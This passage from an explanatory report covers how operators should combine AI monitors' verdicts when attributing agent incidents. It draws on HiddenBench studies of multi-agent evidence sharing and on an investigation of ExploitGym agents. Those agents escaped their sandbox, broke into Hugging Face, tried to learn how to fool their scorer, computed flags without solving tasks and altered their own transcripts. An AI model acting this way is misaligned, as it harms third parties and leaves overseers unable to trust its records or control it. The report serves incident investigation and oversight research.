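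A person could break the tie, as one of the researchers did for ROGUE-AI's 22 values, but it is better to check the evidence on which A, B and C disagree. If the log shows that the agent ordered the deletion before the tool responded, B is right about the second premise, and the tool wasn't the cause.

### Monitors that answer different questions

The three labellers answered the same questions, but monitors sometimes disagree because they check different things. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, October 2026) applied four checks to 456 recorded runs in which an agent handled telephone customers' problems. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and GPT-4.1 played the customer. The checks detect failures and don't name their causes, but they show how verdicts can differ without any of them being wrong.

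The benchmark's outcome test checked whether each run achieved the required result, and 231 runs failed. A rule checker looked for breaches of 19 rules and flagged 338 runs. A support checker flagged 117 runs in which the agent's own readings did not justify certain actions or claims. A trained alarm used statistical patterns in the run so far to warn that the run would fail the outcome test, and it flagged 183 runs.

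In one run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended but restored the line anyway, breaking a rule. The outcome test gave the run full marks because it only required the agent to hand the customer over to a person. In another run, the agent sold a customer more data after reading twice that the customer had plenty left. This broke no rule, but the support checker flagged it because nothing the agent had read justified the sale. An operator who put these verdicts to a vote would lose accurate information about both runs.

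The next table compares the number of runs that each pair of checks flagged with the number expected if the two flagged runs independently.

| Pair of checks | Both | Expected | First only | Second only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and support | 102 | 87 | 236 | 15 |
| Rules and trained alarm | 131 | 136 | 207 | 52 |
| Rules and outcome | 178 | 171 | 160 | 53 |
| Support and trained alarm | 30 | 47 | 87 | 153 |
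| Support and outcome | 46 | 59 | 71 | 185 |
| Trained alarm and outcome | 161 | 93 | 22 | 70 |

The expected counts are only a rough guide, because the four attempts at each task are likely to resemble each other. Most pairs have counts fairly close to the expected ones. The clear exception is the trained alarm and the outcome test, which flagged 161 runs in common when 93 were expected. Huang had trained the alarm on the outcome test's results, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

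Kappa would be misleading here. Calculated from Huang's counts, it is about 0.06 for the rule checker and the outcome test, which would normally suggest that at least one of them is useless. It is about 0.60 for the trained alarm and the outcome test, the only pair in which one check learned from the other. The trained alarm also missed all 30 forbidden restorations. When Huang retrained it to look for them, it caught 22, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. Retraining the alarm on a different question made more difference than adding another monitor trained on the original question would have.

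Huang warns against adding the counts together. The four checks covered 456 runs and produced 869 flags, but only 407 runs had at least one. The totals also depend on which rules the checker includes. In 452 runs, the model broke a twentieth rule, against combining text and a tool call in one message. Including that rule would have raised the number of recorded breaches from 540 to 992 and made nearly every run a failure.

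When two labellers disagree, one may be wrong, or they may have answered different questions. An operator can tell which by asking whether both verdicts could be true. A run can achieve the required result and also break a rule, so both findings belong in the record. But if one labeller calls a tool malicious and another calls it honest, one of them must be wrong. In some disputes about root causes, both verdicts can be true. With Replit's database, for example, one labeller might name the broken rule and another the missing safeguard. A labelling guide that makes them choose the same cause will raise their agreement without showing that the other cause was absent.

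Huang keeps a separate entry for each requirement, recording which check addressed it and how strong the evidence is. The entry for the ban on restoring expired lines lists 30 breaches, whatever the outcome test reported about those runs. The 49 runs that no check flagged don't count as compliant, because each check can find only the kind of failure it was built for.

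## Evidence split among agents: the HiddenBench experiments

An operator can let the monitors discuss an incident until they agree on its cause, instead of collecting their verdicts. Discussion seems most useful when each monitor holds evidence that the others lack, because a fact one mentions becomes available to all. But it helps only if the monitors mention the facts that matter, and groups of people often fail to do this.

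Psychologists study this failure with a design called the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group has to choose among several options, and the facts known to everyone favour a wrong one. Each member also knows something that nobody else does, and these private facts together reveal the right option. Members don't know in advance which of their facts are private. Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows, so they often choose the wrong option.

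Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted the design to language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, first appeared in May 2025.

### Where to evacuate a village

In one HiddenBench task, four community leaders must evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, but a mudslide blocks the trails. The school there can take people but lacks privacy. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

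Each leader also knows one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The leader who knows the river's level may think the bridge is still safe, and the one who knows about the dam doesn't know how high the river already is. Together, their facts mean the bridge is about to flood. The other two facts place the fire on the way to East Town. The mudslide blocks only the walking trails, so the villagers can still drive to North Hill. If any leader keeps quiet, West City or East Town still looks safe.

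### Three monitors and a failed service

Li and colleagues begin their paper with three AI agents diagnosing a system failure. One watches network logs, another hardware sensors and the third software exceptions. To give that scenario the structure of the evacuation task, suppose that an online service fails at 14:05. The candidate causes are a software update, a network fault and overheating. All three monitors know that engineers started installing an update at 13:50 and that the last two failures followed updates.

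| Monitor | What it alone recorded | How it looks in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | The first failed requests all went to machines in rack 7 | The update may have broken those machines first |
| Hardware sensors | A cooling fan in rack 7 had stopped | A routine repair |
| Software exceptions | Rack 7 had not yet received the update | Normal, since engineers update one rack at a time |

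Overheating is the best explanation, because the failure began on machines that had a broken fan and had not received the update. A vote would still pick the update, since every monitor blames it.

Pooling the monitors' probabilities might not help either, just as it couldn't combine the two times in the deleted-files case. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured how much information pooling loses when one agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows what arrived. Pooled probabilities correctly indicated whether the two matched in 44 of 60 pairs of orders and products, while a model that read the specifications got all 60 right. But the Bayesian product matched the exact answer in all 32 cases where three sensor readings were independent given the machine's state.

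### How the tasks were chosen

GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks for HiddenBench. Li and colleagues ran each one ten times with all the facts and ten times with the facts divided. They kept the 57 tasks that agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts, but at most 20% of the time with divided facts before any discussion. Three hand-made tasks and five from earlier studies of people brought the total to 65.

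Because of this filter, the benchmark measures how well agents pool evidence when they have to. The scores don't estimate how often real monitors would miss a cause, because in many incidents a single log is enough to identify it, and the filter removes such cases.

Li and colleagues first tried the three hand-made tasks on 96 people in groups of four and on GPT-4.1. They then tested 15 models on all 65 tasks. The scores are the share of members who chose the right option.

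| Group | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |

When given all the facts, GPT-4.1 did better than people, but it did worse than them after a discussion, so weak reasoning can't explain its failures. The 15 models' average accuracy after discussion was slightly below the one-third expected from guessing at random among three options. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. Models that reasoned better alone didn't reliably form better groups. The GPT and Gemini models date from 2025 or earlier.

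### Agents use a fact but don't ask for it

Groups can fail because members don't share facts or because they don't use the facts they hear. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's score on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. In ordinary discussions, weaker models agreed on an option before they had shared their private facts, while the best ones noticed when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

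Simple remedies did not solve the problem. On the three hand-made tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after 15 rounds of discussion and 13.3% after 20. Warning the agents that they might hold different information raised the score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still far below 73.3%. Adding an agent that argued against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

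Larger groups also did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion improved the score by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and by 0.6 points in groups of seven. Group size may not be the only reason, because each agent held its own private fact, so a group of seven had more facts to combine. Each size above four also had only five tasks.

A short protocol worked much better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes.

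| Condition, 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% | – |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Every agent first discloses everything | 92.6% | 98.2% | – |

The improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Over all 65 tasks, agents using ordinary discussion scored about 34% with GPT-4.1, 55% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% with Flash-Lite, so the starting scores on these 18 tasks are unusually low. The protocol also suits HiddenBench because each agent has only a handful of facts, whereas a monitor with a million log lines has to work out which few are worth mentioning.

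### Tests with documents and more agents

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder job with contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, the researchers identified the smallest set of facts that supports the right answer. Across eight models, including GPT-5.5, dividing these facts among agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 points compared with giving them all to one model. When the agents had to find the facts in the source documents, the rate fell by another 19.9 points. The researchers also chose problems that no agent could solve alone, so these figures don't estimate real failure rates either.

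Messages from some agents made the results worse. In one test on tax problems, some agents had documents to read but none of the key facts. Removing their messages before the final decision raised the success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%. An operator can't do this directly, because nobody knows during an incident which monitor lacks useful evidence. But the result suggests that monitors should be allowed to report that they found nothing relevant.

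The main difficulty may sometimes be combining information rather than sharing it. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split computing problems, such as sorting a long list, among up to 100 agents. The agents exchanged plenty of data but often failed to calculate the right result, and no group of 50 or more solved any of the hardest problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't combine what they had received, but the evidence is indirect because it relies on partial credit for nearly correct answers. Still, an incident that requires matching thousands of timestamps may be closer to this test than to the evacuation task, though ordinary software would do the matching better.

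### When agents withhold dissent

A monitor may also have the right answer but not report it. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a public answer and, in a separate query, for a private one that nobody else would see. Their withholding rate, c, is how often an agent publicly gave the majority's answer when its private answer had been different.

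Their mathematical model predicts when a discussion can overturn a wrong majority. Let a be the chance that an agent that gives the majority's answer in public also adopts it in private. Let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents who are right by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

Withholding loses ca of them, and speaking up gains (1 − c)γ. The number grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which requires c to be below

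c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, a wrong majority can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a hiring task, HiddenBench and two other benchmarks. On HiddenBench and two of the other three, the more a group's withholding rate exceeded its critical value, the less discussion helped, but the pattern was unclear on the fourth. In an experiment with four models, making every agent publicly repeat the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Making agents publish their private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed.

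Newer models that reason before answering withheld less evidence, but they adopted the majority's view more readily and mostly shared evidence that supported their own answers. Turning reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting, made discussion more useful for all six models tested this way. Groups with wrong majorities recovered when private evidence came out. The formula leaves out that evidence, so it underestimated how often they recovered. An operator should therefore ask monitors for evidence against their own verdicts as well as for honest votes.

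Unanimity after a discussion is weak evidence too. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the groups using a DeepSeek V4 model in chat mode and 95.6% of those using it in reasoning mode. When Shao reworded the puzzle, 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed, and 74.0% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

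### Consilience: who should speak, and when to stop

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe a controller that steers a discussion but does not answer the question. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each option. The controller measures how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, and whether the message added evidence or repeated something. It then prompts an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or provide a new fact. It sends requests for evidence to the agent that has spoken least.

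The controller treats agreement as premature if, early in the discussion, the average probability of one answer exceeds 0.70 while the latest message added little evidence. Its simplest version uses fixed rules. It allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one answer has a clear lead, disagreement is low and the agreement isn't premature. The controller can also use a statistical test to replace a proposed step with a better one. The test's guarantee applies to the controller's own score for the discussion, so it gives no added assurance that the answer is correct.

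Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the fixed rules averaged 83%, compared with 26% for agents that spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43% in fixed order, 95% with all the facts and no discussion, and 100% with the rules, so newer models still have trouble pooling evidence without guidance. The size of the gain is less certain because all of Consilience's scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they don't cover the same 65 tasks as the scores they are compared with.

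The average score was 80% whether or not a language model could decide when to stop. Results for individual models were mixed. With that option, the smallest model's score fell from 33% to 22%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 96% to 100%, although Babu and colleagues report that stopping early helped smaller models. The choice of who spoke mattered more, since accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer call on agents that had said little.

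A similar approach seems to help people. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose among job candidates. A language model that didn't know the candidates' qualities summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives. With this help, the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. Some of this increase may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement, because a group counted as right only if all three members chose correctly, and groups with a facilitator were much more often unanimous. Groups with a shared facilitator still mentioned on average only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without one.

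### Having a fresh reader check the evidence

The comparison at the centre of HiddenBench, between a group with divided facts and one agent with all of them, can also serve as a check on a real attribution. It puts the requirement of total evidence into practice:

1. Collect the records that the monitors read, remove duplicates and sort the rest by time.
2. Leave out the monitors' verdicts, confidence levels and discussion.
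3. Give the records to a model that took no part in the discussion, with a list of candidate causes that includes "another cause" and "not enough evidence".
4. Ask for an attribution and for the records that support it.
5. Compare the answer with the joint attribution. If they differ, have a person read the records that the new answer relies on.

In the failed-service case, the reader would see the three facts about rack 7 together, without three verdicts that the update was the cause. In the deleted-files case, it would see that the deletion came before the agent opened the suspicious document.

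HiddenBench's averages allow a rough estimate of how useful it is to compare the reader's verdict with the group's. Suppose the reader is right 80.7% of the time and the group 30.1%, that their errors are independent, and that every error picks the option favoured by the shared facts. When the two disagree, the reader is right about 91% of the time. When they agree, both are wrong about 36% of the time. So disagreement is a good reason to reopen the case, but agreement is much weaker confirmation than it seems. HiddenBench's tasks were chosen to defeat individuals, so real monitors should do better than its groups did, which would make agreement more reassuring and disagreement less decisive.

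The evidence may also be too long for one model to read well. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries and asked about one of them. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when it was allowed eight times as much reasoning. In one of the microservice outages, a single model with all the logs, metrics and traces still blamed the wrong service. If the records are too long, having software select them by time and component is safer than relying on the monitors' summaries, which may omit facts that didn't fit the monitors' verdicts.

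The choice of reader also matters. In Babu and colleagues' tests, agents with all the facts scored from 27% to 95%, depending on the model, and a well-run discussion usually did at least as well, so the reader shouldn't automatically overrule the group. If possible, the reader should come from a different developer than the monitors, although that only partly reduces shared errors.

A reader can also give too much weight to facts that many monitors hold. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave models all the facts and labeled each with the agents that held it. In classic hidden profiles, removing the labels or assigning them at random raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The operator should therefore tell the reader which log a record came from, but not how many monitors read it. In natural discussions, a full transcript was worse than no notes, which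 is another reason to give the reader the original records.

Telling the reader to trust rare facts more would be a mistake. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time when it saw only the private facts and about 70% of the time when it saw all the facts, because the shared facts are designed to mislead. Imel and colleagues then built tasks in which misleading facts could be private too, and on these, favouring rare facts was no better on average than choosing facts at random.

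Some records may be false. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted misleading evidence with one agent and in the information all the agents shared. Groups answered correctly 64.7% of the time but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. Many right answers didn't depend on the false facts, which remained in the group's record and could lead to a wrong decision later. The reader should therefore list records that contradict each other, even if they don't affect the attribution.

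The reader can't recover evidence that nobody recorded, and the record of the Hugging Face attack had such gaps. If rack 7 had no fan sensor, the reader could still determine that the failure began on machines without the update, but it couldn't distinguish overheating from a network fault. The operator should tell it which components had no monitor and when logging was off, so that it doesn't treat a missing warning as a sign that nothing was wrong.

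## The Hugging Face attack: AI analysts and an incomplete record

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a target program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But the agents left messages for one another in a service OpenAI provided for installing software, and they exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they ran commands on production servers and copied private data. They lost access on July 13.

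Investigators needed records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI to identify the attacker. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 but did not connect it to the Hugging Face intrusion. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion.

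The agents' motive was harder to establish. About 700 of them took part in the attack, although no person had told them to and many recognized that it was outside their task.

### Stolen answers or clues about the scorer

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. It added that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Fortune (2026) repeated this explanation a week later.

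OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face for fooling it. In fact, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

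Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour.

| Reason in the agent's own reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
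| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two reasons, so the table doesn't show which mattered more. The analyst also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The two groups would be about equal if 15 of the 60 belonged with the 30, and the investigators had no time to inspect the labels closely. However, they suspect that some agents wanted other agents' records for reasons besides finding a solution, which would reduce the 30 rather than the 60. Many agents were also already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which supports the investigators' conclusion.

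OpenAI's later technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, calls looking up solutions "a primary driver". But it adds that in many cases, agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag because of their reasoning about the scorer. This is close to what Wijk and colleagues found.

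The agents' motives were also only part of the cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One agent gave both conditions as its reason: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The table of motives can't show the effect of such conditions because it covers only agents that joined.

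OpenAI also found in a counterfactual test that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. This suggests that the missing safeguards were also a cause, though OpenAI probably tested other models because it had shut down the main one after the incident.

Rerunning the agents with knowledge of how the scorer worked would directly test the METR and Redwood explanation. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents because they had no access to it. OpenAI had also excluded the effects of training from the scope of their investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that an investigation covering such questions could take weeks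 or months.

### Twelve searches by AI analysts

Each transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning, and many are millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. Three people couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they delegated nearly all the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

The analysts ran twelve searches, each for a specified behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people, helping other agents for no benefit or trying to warn a human. Each search had four stages:

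1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others.
3. That agent went back to some of the transcripts, sometimes with the help of further agents, and wrote a report on how common and how serious the behaviour was.
4. The investigators read what they could of these reports and spot-checked the evidence.

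The final stage was the bottleneck because the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. They also usually read passages that the analysts had selected. Checking these passages could expose false findings, but not anything the analysts had missed.

One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that considered warning a human returned 10 cases, of which only 3 to 6 were genuine.

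The results also depended on how the investigators defined the behaviour. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier, looser searches put the figure at around 50%.

The most important omission was that an early search for deception did not reveal that agents had altered parts of their transcripts, which served as evidence. Wijk and colleagues discovered the tampering during follow-up work and added a search specifically for it, which found at least 96 altered transcripts. That search still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The more specific question probably helped, but the later search also covered more than four times as many transcripts, so the wording may not fully explain the improvement.

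### A second opinion from the same model

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators considered the account substantially misleading. When they asked a second analyst to review the behaviour, it said the first may have *overstated* the concern, because other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

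A majority vote among the two analysts and one investigator would therefore have favoured the more lenient reading. Both analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and even Kohli's panel of nine different models was worth only about two independent votes.

The lenient reading was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that its summaries may make the agents' reasoning look too innocent or their coordination too impressive. If the reasoning looks too innocent, that would affect the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about deception, but this is weak confirmation because its report drew partly on the outside investigation and both relied on OpenAI's records of the same agents.

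The investigators also had no protection against an analyst that lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was partly investigating copies of itself, since it was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have caught any.

A model from another developer would have been a better second reader, at least for a sample of the cases. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company ran its own analysis agents on a separate record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. That log is useful for checking what the attackers did, but it wouldn't contain the private reasoning that investigators need to identify a motive.

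People could also have checked the main motives more systematically. If the analyst had misread 15 of the 60 agents it labelled as mainly interested in the scorer, a person who checked 20 of them at random would expect to find about five errors and almost certainly find at least one. The check would require reading only the reasoning around the moment each agent joined.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

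The investigators received the evidence in stages, over three visits to OpenAI's offices.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then 285 | Signs of intrusion | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | Signs of intrusion | What kinds of message the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics |
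| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Mainly by contact with the main message board | How the attack grew out of earlier projects, and that agents had altered records |

The signs of intrusion included mentions of Hugging Face's web address, its internal systems and the vulnerabilities that the agents used. Searching for these is a sensible way to reconstruct a break-in, but it can distort an investigation of its cause. Suppose 40 agents at a company delete files they should have kept, and 10 of them had opened a suspicious document. An investigator who searches the logs for the document's name will find those 10, and each will seem to support an injection. The search misses the other 30, which never saw the document and would point to a different cause. Several monitors could study the 10 logs and agree, and no rule for combining their verdicts could correct the result.

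In the broader search, investigators looked for any agent that had used the main message board, whether or not it attacked Hugging Face, and learned what the agents had been doing before the attack. From the evening of July 9 until the attack began, most of the activity on the board was on three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with transcripts and manipulating the scoring process. Looking for Hugging Face credentials was a side project. This background makes an interest in the scorer a natural explanation for the attack, which on its own looks more like an attempt to steal answers.

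With the larger set, the investigators also corrected a basic misunderstanding. They had often seen the name "PHASEONE" and thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to a coordinator that was one of the most influential participants and had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. After the second visit, the investigators had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

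Wijk and colleagues don't report what their earlier drafts concluded about motives, so readers can't tell whether the new transcripts reversed that finding or only strengthened it. They substantially expanded and revised the report after each later visit. In the second draft, they warned that they could be missing important events, because a simple test had shown that most of the relevant activity was absent.

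### Tracing messages to their authors

The test compares two records of the same events. OpenAI had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and separate transcripts of the agents that wrote them. If the set of transcripts is complete, an investigator should be able to pick a message at random and find in the transcripts both the agent that wrote it and the action that posted it.

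On the second visit, an AI analyst tried this with 100 random messages. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst traced only three of those to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts, which had been chosen for signs of intrusion, covered roughly 30% of the attack activity.

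On August 3, the investigators proposed using a broader set of evidence, but OpenAI kept using the existing transcripts because collecting more would take a lot of time. After confirming the gap, OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a fuller set.

On the third visit, the analyst traced 93 of 100 new randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. It matched six more to an agent but couldn't find the action, mostly because a transcript had ended early or the system had lost part of it in a reset. It couldn't identify the author of the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

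This test alone doesn't quite justify the confidence of the first estimate, because one failure in 100 could occur even if about 5% of the messages came from agents outside the set. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the tracing, so false matches could have made the record look more complete than it was. But the improvement is much too large for such errors to explain.

The test can only find missing authors of messages that are on the board. The sample would not include an agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting, or a conversation held elsewhere. The agents did use other channels, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unapproved communication that went through its software service, and the investigators' searches suggested that little took place outside it.

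### Whether the record was intact

Even a complete record can be false, and agents had deliberately altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were obvious tests, and none would change their account of the attack. However, they can't rule out subtler alterations, because a successful one might leave no trace in the transcript.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The company may have meant different logs or different attempts, since the statement comes in a discussion that also covers training. An operator would need to know which logs and attempts the statement covers before trusting monitors that read those logs.

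The copy of the message board could also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents gained control of the system that stored the messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they think tampering is unlikely to have materially changed the copy.

Even the times of events were partly estimates, because the transcripts didn't record a time for each action. The analysts estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. In the case of the deleted files, a three-minute gap ruled out the suspicious document. If those times had been estimates, an investigator would have had to check how close each one was to a known time before relying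 on such a small gap.

Anyone checking a joint attribution should therefore ask how the records were selected, what share of events they cover and whether the agents under investigation could have changed them. For the deleted files, investigators could take 50 random deletions from the storage provider's log and look for the command behind each one in the agents' transcripts. Deletions without a command would indicate missing records or a process that nobody monitored. Investigators could then take commands from the transcripts and check that the storage log shows their effects. A command with no recorded effect might have failed, or somebody might have altered one of the logs.

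The second log has to come from a system that the agents can't change. It also helps to know why records are missing. If random resets erased 5% of them, the rest are probably representative, but if an agent chose which 5% to remove, the missing records may show the cause.
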